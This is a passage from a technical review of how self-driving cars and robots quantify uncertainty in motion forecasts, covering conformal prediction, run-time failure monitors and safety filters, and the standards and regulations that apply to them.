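With 1,000 trajectories, a 5% allowance becomes 1.1%, so the radius has to cover 98.9% of the calibration scores instead of 95%.

The guarantee averages over new cases, so it can hold even when one group is badly covered, and more recordings don't fix this. If 95% of pedestrians walk steadily and 5% suddenly change direction, circles that contain 94% of the steady walkers and only 14% of the others still have 90% coverage overall, but they give almost no protection from the pedestrians most likely to walk into the robot's path.

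Calibrating each kind of situation separately restores the guarantee within each group. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted real drives from the nuPlan dataset into four groups and calibrated a transformer's 8 s forecasts separately for each. Each region's size is set separately along and across the lane. They also cut each forecast off at the time a risk score, based on the region's size, passes a threshold they chose.

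| Situation | Coverage (target 90%) | Average region area | Usable forecast at 90% | Usable forecast at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 1.0 s | 3.9 s |
| "Roundabout" | 92.8% | 118 m² | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 0.7 s | 1.1 s |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |

The "roundabout" group actually consists of nuPlan scenes in pick-up and drop-off areas.

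The regions differ in area by a factor of seven, so using a single size for all traffic would be misleading. An area of 691 m² is a square 26 m on each side, which would block most of an intersection. Reliable coverage at 8 s was possible, but by Shu and colleagues' threshold, less than a second of the forecast at an intersection was usable.

Coverage for lane changes was slightly below the target, at 88.3%, and also fell short at the 95% level, at 93.7%. This may be because the coverage test was stricter than the calibration. The forecaster predicts several possible paths, and during calibration Shu and colleagues measured the error from whichever path was closest at each moment and in each direction. In the test, one path has to fit for the full 8 s, though it can be any of the predicted paths. Which path will fit isn't known in advance, so a planner has to avoid the regions around all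 of them to benefit from the stated coverage.

Shu and colleagues don't report how a single calibration for all traffic would have performed in each group, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The groups also came from labels in the dataset, but a car on the road has to recognize the situation itself, and a pedestrian about to turn suddenly may show no sign of it. Each group also needs its own recordings, so an object as rare as the pickup under tow in Phoenix can't have its own group.

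### People who react to the robot

Conformal prediction also assumes that the robot's plan doesn't affect the people around it, but pedestrians react to a robot much as other drivers react to a self-driving car. Once the planner uses the new circles to choose a different route, people move differently, so the calibration recordings are no longer exchangeable with the new motion.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of coverage in a simulation. A car drives past a pedestrian who moves away more strongly as the car gets closer, but the forecaster assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking at a constant velocity. The target was for 90% of pedestrians to stay within the prediction circles for all 50 steps (5 s). Calibrating once and keeping the result gave a radius of about 0.54 m, and coverage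 fell to almost zero.

Coverage fell this far because nearly every pedestrian moved away from the car by a similar distance. Once that distance exceeded the circles' radius, nearly every forecast missed. Because the pedestrians were moving away, these misses don't mean that the car nearly hit someone each time. But a real pedestrian might step forward when a car slows down, and then a miss would be dangerous.

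Recalibrating after each change of plan did not maintain coverage either. Each new calibration reflects how people reacted to the last plan, but the planner immediately uses it to make a new plan, to which people may react differently. In the simulation, coverage dropped to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the plan stopped changing.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction gives up exchangeability and corrects the region while the robot is running. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) applied it to planning in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, with a drone avoiding a flying frisbee as their test. After each step the software updates its allowance:

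new allowance = old allowance + γ · (target miss rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last region missed and 0 if it held. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss cuts the allowance by 4.5 percentage points, which enlarges the next region. A hit raises it by 0.5 points. The allowance stays level over time only if one region in ten misses.

This restores average coverage over time, however people behave. If the allowance starts at 10%, the theorem guarantees average coverage over T steps of at least 90% − 3/T. This minimum is 75% after 20 steps, 87% after 100 and 89.7% after 1,000. At ten steps a second, an encounter with a pedestrian may be over after 20 or 30 steps. Huang and colleagues therefore object that the method needs a long warm-up among people.

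A coverage guarantee averaged over time can also be met if the regions miss each time a pedestrian steps out but make up for it while the sidewalk is empty. The theorem covers only forecasts one step ahead, because the software can't check a 3 s forecast until 3 s later. After three misses in a row in this example, the allowance falls below zero and the region becomes infinite, which leaves the planner with no route. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive regions around a recurrent network's forecasts to block unsafe actions, so its filter has the same limits.

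Huang and colleagues instead calibrate on simulated reactions to the plan the robot is about to carry out. The planner first makes a plan as if the forecasts were perfect. A simulator shows how the crowd would respond, the software computes new radii from the forecast errors in those simulations, and the planner tries again. This repeats until the plan and the radii settle or the software reaches a set number of rounds. The method can restore coverage for the planned motion without warm-up, but only for the simulated crowd. The simulator uses a standard collision-avoidance rule for every person, and real pedestrians who are distracted or in a hurry may not follow it. The coverage also applies to each time step separately, so it doesn't guarantee that a person's whole path stays inside the prediction regions.

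Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' own remedy makes the regions robust to a limited shift in behavior. The planner starts with a radius large enough to be safe and carries out its plan many times while recording how people move. It then calculates the next radius from two parts: the threshold q from the latest recordings, and an extra amount for how much people might change their behavior when the plan changes. Suppose that changing the radius by 1 m can increase the forecast errors by at most κ meters. When q is smaller than the current radius r, the new radius r′ has to satisfy r′ = q + κ(r − r′), which gives

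r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

The radius therefore shrinks gradually instead of dropping straight to q. In a simulation with one planned drone among five others, r started at 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m. Four rounds later it was 1.02 m, and coverage stayed above 90% throughout. In the pedestrian simulation, the robust method kept coverage at the 90% target with a radius that settled at about 0.78 m, about 44% larger than the radius that failed.

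The drone test is weaker evidence that the correction is necessary, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, their behavior changed little, and all the methods avoided collisions in every run. The proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below 1/3, but the drone test used 0.6, so the proof does not guarantee the convergence observed there.

The method needs many runs in the same situation. It used 1,000 per plan in the pedestrian test and 200 in the drone test. Such repetition is realistic for a delivery robot on a fixed route but not for a car that meets a particular arrangement of people only once.

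The limit on how strongly people react is harder to supply. The proof assumes that a small change in the car's motion causes only a small change in the pedestrian's. But a person at the curb may wait if a car approaches at 30 km/h and start crossing if it approaches at 25 km/h. After 3 s of walking, they would be about 4 m from where they would have stood waiting. Near the speed at which the person switches from waiting to crossing, even a tiny difference in the car's speed can cause this 4 m difference in position, so no finite κ would be large enough.

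## Monitors that forecast a robot's own failure

A run-time monitor forecasts whether a robot is about to fail, for example by leaving its lane or toppling a stack of blocks. When failure looks likely or the forecast is too uncertain, the system can raise an alarm, override the planned action or choose a different motion. The system needs only a probability to raise an alarm, but a person or another program then has to respond in time. To override the planned action, it needs a safer action to replace it.

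### Raising an alarm

A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands doesn't output positions and speeds for a monitor to check. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) trained predictors to estimate, from recent images alone, the probability that such a system will be safe a given number of steps later. In their two simulated tasks, a racing car was safe while it was on the track, and a pole balanced on a moving cart was safe while it leaned by no more than 6 degrees. The forecasts reached up to 200 steps ahead for the car and 27 for the pole. Each forecast concerns a single moment, so a car that leaves the track and returns by step 200 counts as safe in a 200-step forecast.

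Some of Mao and colleagues' predictors were single networks that mapped images directly to an answer. Others were modular: one network compressed the images, a recurrent network forecast future images or latent states, and a separate classifier, the *evaluator*, judged whether the forecast looked safe. The modular designs lost accuracy faster as the horizon grew, although the researchers had expected them to do better at long horizons because they learn how the system moves. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of forecasting latent states coherently over many steps.

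They then corrected the predicted probabilities using held-out data. The *calibration error* is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups of similar forecasts. For one single-network design, the correction reduced this error from 0.15 to 0.01 for the car at 200 steps and from 0.49 to 0.006 for the pole at 27 steps.

A small average calibration error can hide large individual errors. At 200 steps, a modular predictor for the car had a calibration error of only 0.001, but the intervals around its probabilities were 0.41 wide on average, compared with 0.02 for the single network. Errors in opposite directions likely canceled within the groups, which lowered the calibration error.

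Mao and colleagues also balanced the data, so half of the test cases were unsafe. Suppose a predictor outputs a 20% chance of failure for some images, and that this probability is correct for the balanced data. If only one moment in 1,000 leads to a failure on the road, the same images would mean a chance of about 1 in 4,000. Engineers would have to recalibrate the monitor for the failure rate expected in actual use.

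*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) added newer networks, including transformers, and a physical test in which a Donkey Car, a small camera-driven racing car, had to stay in the right-hand lane. The table shows the best single network and the best modular design by F1 score for each task at the longest horizon. The F1 score is 100% when a predictor identifies every safe case and never calls an unsafe case safe.

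| Task and horizon | Design | F1 score | Unsafe cases predicted safe | Calibration error, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 steps | Single | 75.1% | 45% | 0.19; 0.05 |
| Racing car, 180 steps | Modular | 79.0% | 36% | 0.05; 0.0002 |
| Cart and pole, 30 steps | Single | 95.2% | 34% | 0.74; 0.006 |
| Cart and pole, 30 steps | Modular | 95.2% | 31% | 0.08; 0.01 |
| Donkey Car, 90 steps | Single | 77.2% | 43% | 0.28; 0.07 |
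| Donkey Car, 90 steps | Modular | 77.2% | 42% | 0.22; 0.15 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that modular designs do better at long horizons, the opposite of the 2023 finding. The F1 scores support this only for the simulated racing car. In the other two tasks, the best modular and single-network scores are identical to two decimal places, so the two types tied, unless the published table contains a copying error. The racing-car result depends on one modular design, a transformer that compresses each image into codes from a fixed list. The other three modular designs scored below all the single-network designs at 180 steps.

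The correction worked much less well on the physical car, leaving errors of 7 and 15 percentage points. The simulated car's error of 0.0002 is suspiciously low, because with 60,000 test samples, chance alone would usually produce a larger error even for a perfectly calibrated predictor.

In modular designs, the evaluator also learns from real images but has to judge forecast ones, which are often distorted. On strongly distorted forecasts of the racing car, it classified 53% of unsafe cases as safe, compared with 0.4% on real images. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by making several altered copies of each forecast image, for example by rotating it, and adjusting the evaluator so that its answers became more consistent and confident. This adjustment could also make the evaluator's probabilities overconfident, which the tests comparing evaluators would not detect because they measured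 only yes-or-no answers.

Both studies use conformal prediction to limit the calibration error within each group of similar probabilities. In the 2025 tests, the limits averaged 4 to 9 percentage points and held in 96% to 99% of cases, against a target of 95%. They apply to a group's average, so a single forecast can be off by more. The calibration data fix each group's interval width in advance, so an unfamiliar scene that gets a confident probability also gets the usual interval for that group, although Mao and colleagues expect the intervals to widen on unfamiliar trajectories. The guarantee also assumes that every example comes from a separate trajectory. This seems unlikely for the Donkey Car, whose 10,000 or more labeled images presumably came from far fewer drives.

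Labeled failures are expensive to collect with physical robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that work without them by checking for inconsistent behavior and lack of progress on the task. But checks for inconsistency can miss errors, as they did on the ANYmal D robot.

### Overriding the action

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a *safety filter*: a component that overrides a planned action when it predicts that the action will lead to harm or to an unfamiliar situation. UNISafe makes its forecasts with an RSSM trained on recordings, and a classifier recognizes known failures in the RSSM's latent states.

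The classifier is useless if the forecast is wrong. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the recordings never showed a simulated car entering a certain hazard. Given actions that drove the car into that hazard, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter using this forecast alone would have allowed the actions.

UNISafe therefore treats unfamiliar territory as a failure in its own right. An ensemble of 5 or 10 small networks predicts the next latent state, each network giving a mean and a variance. The uncertainty is

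u = spread of the combined prediction − average spread of the individual predictions,

where "spread" is an entropy, a measure that grows as a distribution widens. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, u is large. It therefore measures epistemic uncertainty and leaves out the randomness on which the networks agree.

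The filter combines this uncertainty with the known failures in a safety margin, which is negative in a known failure state or when u exceeds a threshold ε. It then works out how well the robot could do from each state:

value now = the smaller of (margin now) and (best value reachable at the next step).

The value is the smallest margin along the best available route. If it is negative, every route leads to a known failure or an unfamiliar state. Before each action, the filter checks the value of the state the action would lead to. If the value is high enough, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it takes a fallback action chosen to keep the value as high as possible. The filter can therefore intervene while the robot can still avoid failure, rather than after a block has started to fall. Seo and colleagues learn the values and fallback actions by trial and error inside the model, so both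 are approximate.

To set ε, they take the 95th percentile of u in each held-out trajectory and rank these values. With 100 trajectories and an allowed error rate of 5%, ε is the 96th smallest value. Conformal prediction then guarantees at least a 95% chance that u stays below ε for at least 95% of the steps in a new trajectory from the same source.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

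| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but one attempt in five still failed. Seo and colleagues say it had the lowest failure rate, but a simpler measure that doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty had a slightly lower one, with more than a quarter of attempts running out of time. A robot can fail less often just by being cautious, so the success rate is the fairer comparison.

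Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. The model learned from 720 recordings, including 90 failures. A human operator could tilt and pull blocks freely, and the filter stepped in when the operator's movements became erratic. When the researchers replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had brought the tower down, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with a filter that considered only known failures. This is good evidence that the method works outside simulation, but because the replay used only failed attempts, it couldn't measure how often UNISafe blocks a safe move.

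### Checking a whole plan before acting

UNISafe learns its decisions in advance. A *predictive safety filter* instead searches for a safe plan at every step. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, built one called UPSi for models that forecast measured states, such as positions and speeds. It looks for a series of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and satisfies three conditions:

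- Every state that the system's own noise could produce respects the safety limits.
- The forecast stays where the model is sufficiently certain.
- The plan ends in a region where the system can remain safe indefinitely.

UPSi's dynamics model is an ensemble like the one in PETS. The filter measures certainty, for each state variable, by

noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance),

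and averages the results. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 cm and the ensemble disagreement 1 cm, the certainty is 0.9. If the disagreement is 9 cm, it is 0.1. Disagreement therefore decides whether a forecast is acceptable, while only the noise decides how wide the region of possible states is.

This avoids carrying epistemic uncertainty through the rollout, but it assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever it is certain enough. Because certainty is a ratio, it can also be high when the error is large. With noise of 50 cm, a disagreement of 17 cm still gives a certainty of about 0.9. If the disagreement comes from a bias that persists from step to step, the true path can leave the predicted region.

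Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the regions contain every possible state if the model is unbiased in familiar situations and doesn't underestimate the noise, and if the noise has a known limit. In a test on a simulated cart and pole, the regions contained all 100,000 trajectories. The model was trained on 30,000 rollouts, and the researchers supplied constants that engineers often don't know.

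The filter they implemented departs from the proof by testing certainty only along the central forecast, using a simpler formula for the regions, and penalizing limit violations in the search instead of forbidding them. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these changes break the guarantee. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone, controllers learning with the filter violated the safety limits less often than with an earlier ensemble-based filter, and earned about the same reward. The improvement was larger for the cart and the drone, possibly because the earlier filter had no certainty condition and models encounter more unfamiliar states when there are many variables. The search is still too slow for real-time use.

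UPSi allows for random disturbances, whereas UNISafe models only the expected outcome. But UNISafe works from camera images and can compute a latent forecast and its uncertainty in under 0.1 s on a desktop computer.

### Choosing a different motion

A robot facing a closed door may not know whether to push or pull, and a filter that avoids uncertainty could keep it from trying either. *UF-RNN* (Hiruma, Ito and Ogata, 2025) instead uses uncertainty to choose what to try. Its recurrent network predicts the next camera features and joint angles, each with a variance, and the robot moves to the predicted angles.

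Before each movement, the network makes five copies of its internal memory and adds random noise to each, with more noise when its last prediction was uncertain. It runs each copy forward for up to 10 steps (1 s), feeding that copy's predictions back in as input, and continues with the copy whose predicted variance falls most. The robot therefore favors motions that should make what follows easier to predict.

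In simulation, a robot arm had to open doors that looked alike but needed a push, a pull or a sideways slide. The network controlling it, UF-RNN, learned from only five successful demonstrations of each motion and opened the door in about 80% of 30 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 60% to 90%. Without simulated futures, the same network rarely learned more than one or two of the three motions reliably. Adding random noise without choosing among futures sometimes produced all three, but inconsistently from one stage of training to the next.

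In tests on a real arm with only push and pull doors, the noise-only version did about as well as UF-RNN. But when a person held a pull door shut for a few seconds, UF-RNN tried short pushes and then returned to pulling, while the noise-only version kept pulling. Hiruma and colleagues describe this behavior but don't report how often it occurred.

The variance comes from a single network whose calibration was not tested. Choosing the future with the largest drop in variance can favor one in which the network is confidently wrong. This does little harm at a door, because a wrong push moves nothing and the robot can try again, but a car that tests whether another driver will yield may not get a second attempt.

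### Missed failures and false alarms

Moving a threshold trades missed failures for false alarms. Seo and colleagues measured this tradeoff with a simulated car whose true safe region they could calculate. The recordings for this test contained no failures.

| Threshold | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated value minus 0.3 | 3% | 15% |
| Calibrated value | 5% | 7% |
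| Calibrated value plus 0.3 | 56% | 1% |

The calibrated threshold was a good compromise, but the conformal guarantee limits only false alarms, which occur when familiar motion exceeds ε. It doesn't limit how often unfamiliar motion stays below ε and goes undetected. That rate depends on the ensemble and can't be determined from familiar data alone. The 5% in the table comes from one simulated hazard and may not hold for others.

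The permitted false-alarm rate is also high for a vehicle. If 5% of steps exceed the threshold and a car makes ten decisions a second, the filter raises an alarm every 2 s on average.

When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. The best modular predictor for the racing car at 180 steps missed 36% of unsafe cases. If half of the test cases were safe, its F1 score implies that it also raised an alarm in about 11% of safe ones. If one moment in 1,000 on the road led to a failure, then in 100,000 moments the monitor would catch 64 failures, miss 36 and raise about 11,300 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 180 would be real, and an operator would soon stop responding. Concern about false alarms also led Uber to delay braking by one second.

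### Disagreement that fades along the rollout

UNISafe and UPSi depend on disagreement being high where the forecast is wrong. But in the RSSMs that Berger and colleagues tested, disagreement fell during rollouts from unfamiliar starting states even as the error grew.

UNISafe partly guards against this by using the smallest margin along the route as its value. Disagreement above the threshold at one early step therefore marks the whole route as a failure, even if disagreement drops afterwards. UPSi likewise requires certainty at every step before the last. Neither rule helps with rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low throughout.

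The calibration doesn't cover this case either. Seo and colleagues set ε on recorded trajectories, where a camera image corrects every latent state, but the filter's values come from imagined states that no image has corrected. A threshold that is right for corrected states may therefore be too high for imagined ones.

Taking a new image before every action limits how much forecast error builds up, because each check starts from a fresh estimate. A filter that predicts one step ahead from a current image can catch a bad grip on a Jenga block in time. But the monitor on a fast-moving car has to detect danger several seconds into the rollout, where disagreement among predictions is least reliable.

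### A fallback that is itself safe

Mao and colleagues do not study how to respond to an alarm, for example by handing control to a person or a backup controller. UNISafe does provide a fallback action, but that action comes from the same model whose forecasts the filter has flagged as unreliable. If the model wrongly predicts how a block will slide, the fallback action may also topple the tower.

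Seo and colleagues therefore add a rule that the robot halts and asks for help if the fallback action would also produce high disagreement. In the Jenga task, the arm halted when the scene looked very different from the training images but continued when only the color of the target block had changed.

UPSi makes an assumption that is harder to meet, that engineers already have a controller that keeps the system safe from its starting states. As the filter collects data, it enlarges the region in which a plan may end. The original controller may not work everywhere in this larger region, so the practical version doesn't rely on it there. If the search finds no acceptable plan, the filter continues with the last one it found. That plan is only as reliable as the forecast it was based on, which gets older with every failed search.

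Halting suits a robot arm fixed to a table, but a walking robot may fall if it stops in mid-stride, and a car can't stop at once. At a highway speed of 30 m/s, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs more than 4 s and about 64 m to stop. Someone or something has to steer it during that time, and if the only model available is the one that triggered the halt, the car still relies on forecasts that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable.

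## What safety standards and regulators ask of a forecast

A company that wants to run driverless cars has to convince others that its forecasts, monitors and fallbacks are good enough. It often does so with a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety argument starts from a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe on these streets at up to 40 mph". The company splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. A narrow claim about forecasting might be that the 95% regions for oncoming cars contain 95% of the paths those cars take over the next 4 s. Coverage measured on held-out drives would be evidence for it. A reviewer would then ask whether those drives included speeding cars, whether the software has changed since, and what the robotaxi does in the other 5% of cases.

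Coverage alone can't support the broad safety claim, because a forecast miss may be harmless or fatal. The safety case has to connect coverage to that claim, and standards and regulations differ in how much they prescribe about how to do so.

### Voluntary standards for cars

Five voluntary standards matter most for forecasting in self-driving cars. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the newest, ISO/TS 5083, in April 2025 and marked it for revision that December. ISO (2025) describes it as guidance for level 3 and level 4 systems. A level 3 car drives itself but may need a person to take over, while a level 4 car needs no one to take over within its stated conditions.

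| Standard | Subject | Evidence it calls for | Bearing on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without a fault | Tests of known hazards and a search for unknown ones | Covers a wrong forecast as a performance shortfall |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | An argument based on data, testing and monitoring in use | Covers wrong outputs from a learned model |
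| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Level 3 and 4 driving systems | Evidence from design, testing and use on the road | Covers the driving system as a whole |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | Safety cases for autonomous products | A complete safety case and an independent assessment | Has a section on prediction |
| IEEE 2846 (2022) | Assumptions about other road users | A stated set of assumptions | Uses limits on behavior instead of probabilities |

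None of the five sets a required miss rate, coverage or horizon.

Older safety standards dealt mainly with faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Companies that traced collisions to wrong forecasts didn't mention anything breaking in their filings. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A pickup towed backwards at an angle was presumably a hazardous situation unknown to Waymo until December 2023. Developers have to look for such situations through analysis, simulation and driving, and then argue that the ones they haven't found are rare enough. They choose the acceptable rate of harm themselves and use it to work out how much testing they need.

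ISO/PAS 8800 applies most directly to a learned forecaster. The developer can use calibration tests and detectors of unfamiliar inputs as evidence under it, but decides which measures to use and what results are good enough. A forecaster with 90% coverage at 8 s could therefore pass or fail depending on the rest of the developer's safety argument.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes UL 4600 as covering safety case development, behavioral transparency and system-level assurance. In practice, the standard is a long list of topics that a safety case must address. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the vehicle is in use. One indicator could be the share of oncoming cars that leave their 95% regions. If that share rose to 8%, the claim of 95% coverage would be false even if no car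 had crashed.

*From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) describes IEEE 2846 as a standard on assumptions for mathematical models used in safety-related vehicle behavior. These include assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake and how fast a pedestrian might walk. The standard identifies which quantities need a limit, and the developer chooses the values.

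### The UN and EU rules

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Negotiators developed the texts in parallel to keep the technical requirements consistent (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

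UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognize one another's approvals. Under the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026 and can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027. The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a model for national law. The United States takes part in the treaty behind it, but each country follows its own process to adopt all, part or none of such a text, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

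Both texts rely less on strict tests and pass marks than on the company's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring after launch, according to Japan's representative in the negotiations (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The draft global regulation included duties such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but the law firm Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in it (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The draft therefore set no miss rate for a forecast, and a manufacturer could meet it without forecasting probabilities.

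Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, reports that an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, and accepted that their approaches may differ. One company might compare its car with a simulated reference driver, while another might check whether the car behaves as a careful driver would. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance for both UN texts could be adopted in March 2027.

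Two proposals in the UN talks concern forecasting. One, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would have safety cases account for children and animals being less predictable than other road users. The other, from Japan, concerns end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include how little anyone can see of these systems' decision-making. An end-to-end system may never output a separate forecast of an oncoming car's motion, so engineers may have no interval whose coverage they can test. Japan has so far proposed only a process for deciding whether such systems need their own requirements.

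The European Union already has binding rules with numerical requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in set areas, on fixed routes and in automated parking. It requires "anticipatory behaviour" toward other road users but doesn't specify how accurate a forecast must be. The file that manufacturers submit has a heading for "uncertainty of the results", but this covers the results of their safety tests, not the forecasts a car makes while driving.

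The regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours, as an overall target. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is no higher than in comparable transport. The other numbers describe situations the car must handle. Suppose another vehicle cuts in ahead, and the self-driving car is faster by v. Let β be the self-driving car's braking rate, ρ its reaction time and τ the time its brakes take to reach full force. It can avoid a collision if the time to collision, at unchanged speeds, is at least

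v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

The first term is the time needed for braking, and the last allows for the gradual build-up of braking force. With β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 s and τ at 0.3 s, the formula gives the times in the regulation's table. For vehicles with standing passengers, β is 2.4 m/s² and τ is 0.12 s.

| Speed difference | Must avoid a collision above | With standing passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
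| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible at least 0.72 s before it cut in. These tests measure how quickly the car reacts to a maneuver that has already begun, so they provide little evidence about an 8 s forecast, which should have shown beforehand that the other vehicle might change lanes.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. It lifted the annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type, but only for automated parking. Parking systems may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in their path.

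The United States has no comparable federal rule, and NHTSA relies on voluntary guidance. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces a replacement for its 2017 document. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the planned chapters include one on the safety case, and the comment period ends on July 31, 2027.

### Rules for robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms and the workplaces around them. Unlike the car standards, it provides a method for calculating how far a robot must stay from a person. The required distance is the sum of:

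- how far the person could walk while the robot reacts and stops
- how far the robot moves in that time
- an allowance for a hand or arm reaching in before the sensors notice
- the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it must assume the person is moving straight toward the robot at 1.6 m/s. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop. In that time, the person could cover 0.64 m and the robot would cover 0.25 m. With 0.1 m added for measurement uncertainty, the required distance is about 1 m before any allowance for reaching.

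This calculation accounts for uncertainty about where the person is now, but it assumes a worst-case walking speed instead of forecasting where the person will go. That speed allows for 1.6 m of movement in 1 s, whereas the learned forecast that Busellato and colleagues used for a worker's hand was off by only 7.3 cm on average at 1 s. A company that wanted to use the smaller figure would have to show that its forecast is reliable enough for a safety function. For many robot safety functions, that means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

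ISO 10218 is meant for industrial arms, so it doesn't fit a walking robot such as ANYmal D well. From January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) applies to any such robot sold in the EU. It requires a risk assessment but doesn't set an accuracy that forecasts must meet. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within their defined task and space. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have such behavior. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a forecaster that no longer changes after training, such as the model in a safety filter. If it doesn't, a company could avoid the outside assessment by not updating the model in use.

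### From missed forecasts to deaths per hour

Neither the EU's target nor the reliability level for robots is defined in terms of missed forecasts, so an engineer has to work out how often a miss leads to harm. A car that makes a new 8 s forecast every 8 s makes 450 an hour. If 1% of them miss, the car has 4.5 misses an hour. Most are harmless, because the other vehicle ends up somewhere the car wasn't going. The table shows the remaining steps from a miss to harm, using invented proportions.

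| Event | Share of the row above | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The car makes a forecast | – | 450 |
| The forecast misses | 1 in 100 | 4.5 |
| The other vehicle enters the car's planned path | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045 |
| New forecasts and emergency braking fail to prevent a collision | 1 in 100 | 0.000045 |
| Someone dies | 1 in 100 | 0.00000045 |

The result is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 4.5 times the EU's suggested target. The company could reach the target by reducing the miss rate to 0.2% or by making the car better at recovering from a miss. Whether a 1% miss rate is safe therefore depends partly on how well the car recovers.

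The weak point of this calculation is the share of misses in which recovery fails. New forecasts often repeat the error in the old one. In Tempe, for example, Uber's forecasts kept placing the pedestrian outside the car's lane. If recovery fails once in ten misses of this kind instead of once in 100, the death rate is ten times higher. A safety case therefore needs evidence about recovery after a wrong forecast, and emergency braking tests in which the forecast was right can't provide it.

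A company might instead try to make misses so rare that the later steps hardly matter. Suppose it wants to show that fewer than one forecast in a million misses. If the true miss rate is p and forecasts are independent, the chance of no misses in n forecasts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident, the company would therefore need about three million forecasts without a miss, or some 6,700 hours of driving. A single miss would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million forecasts, or 10,500 hours.

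A fleet of 1,000 cars can drive 6,700 hours in less than a day, but its forecasts are not independent. Forecasts made a tenth of a second apart share 79 of their 80 steps, so the calculation counts only one every 8 s. Even forecasts that don't overlap may concern the same driver, junction or rainstorm. Misses can also recur across a fleet, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup.

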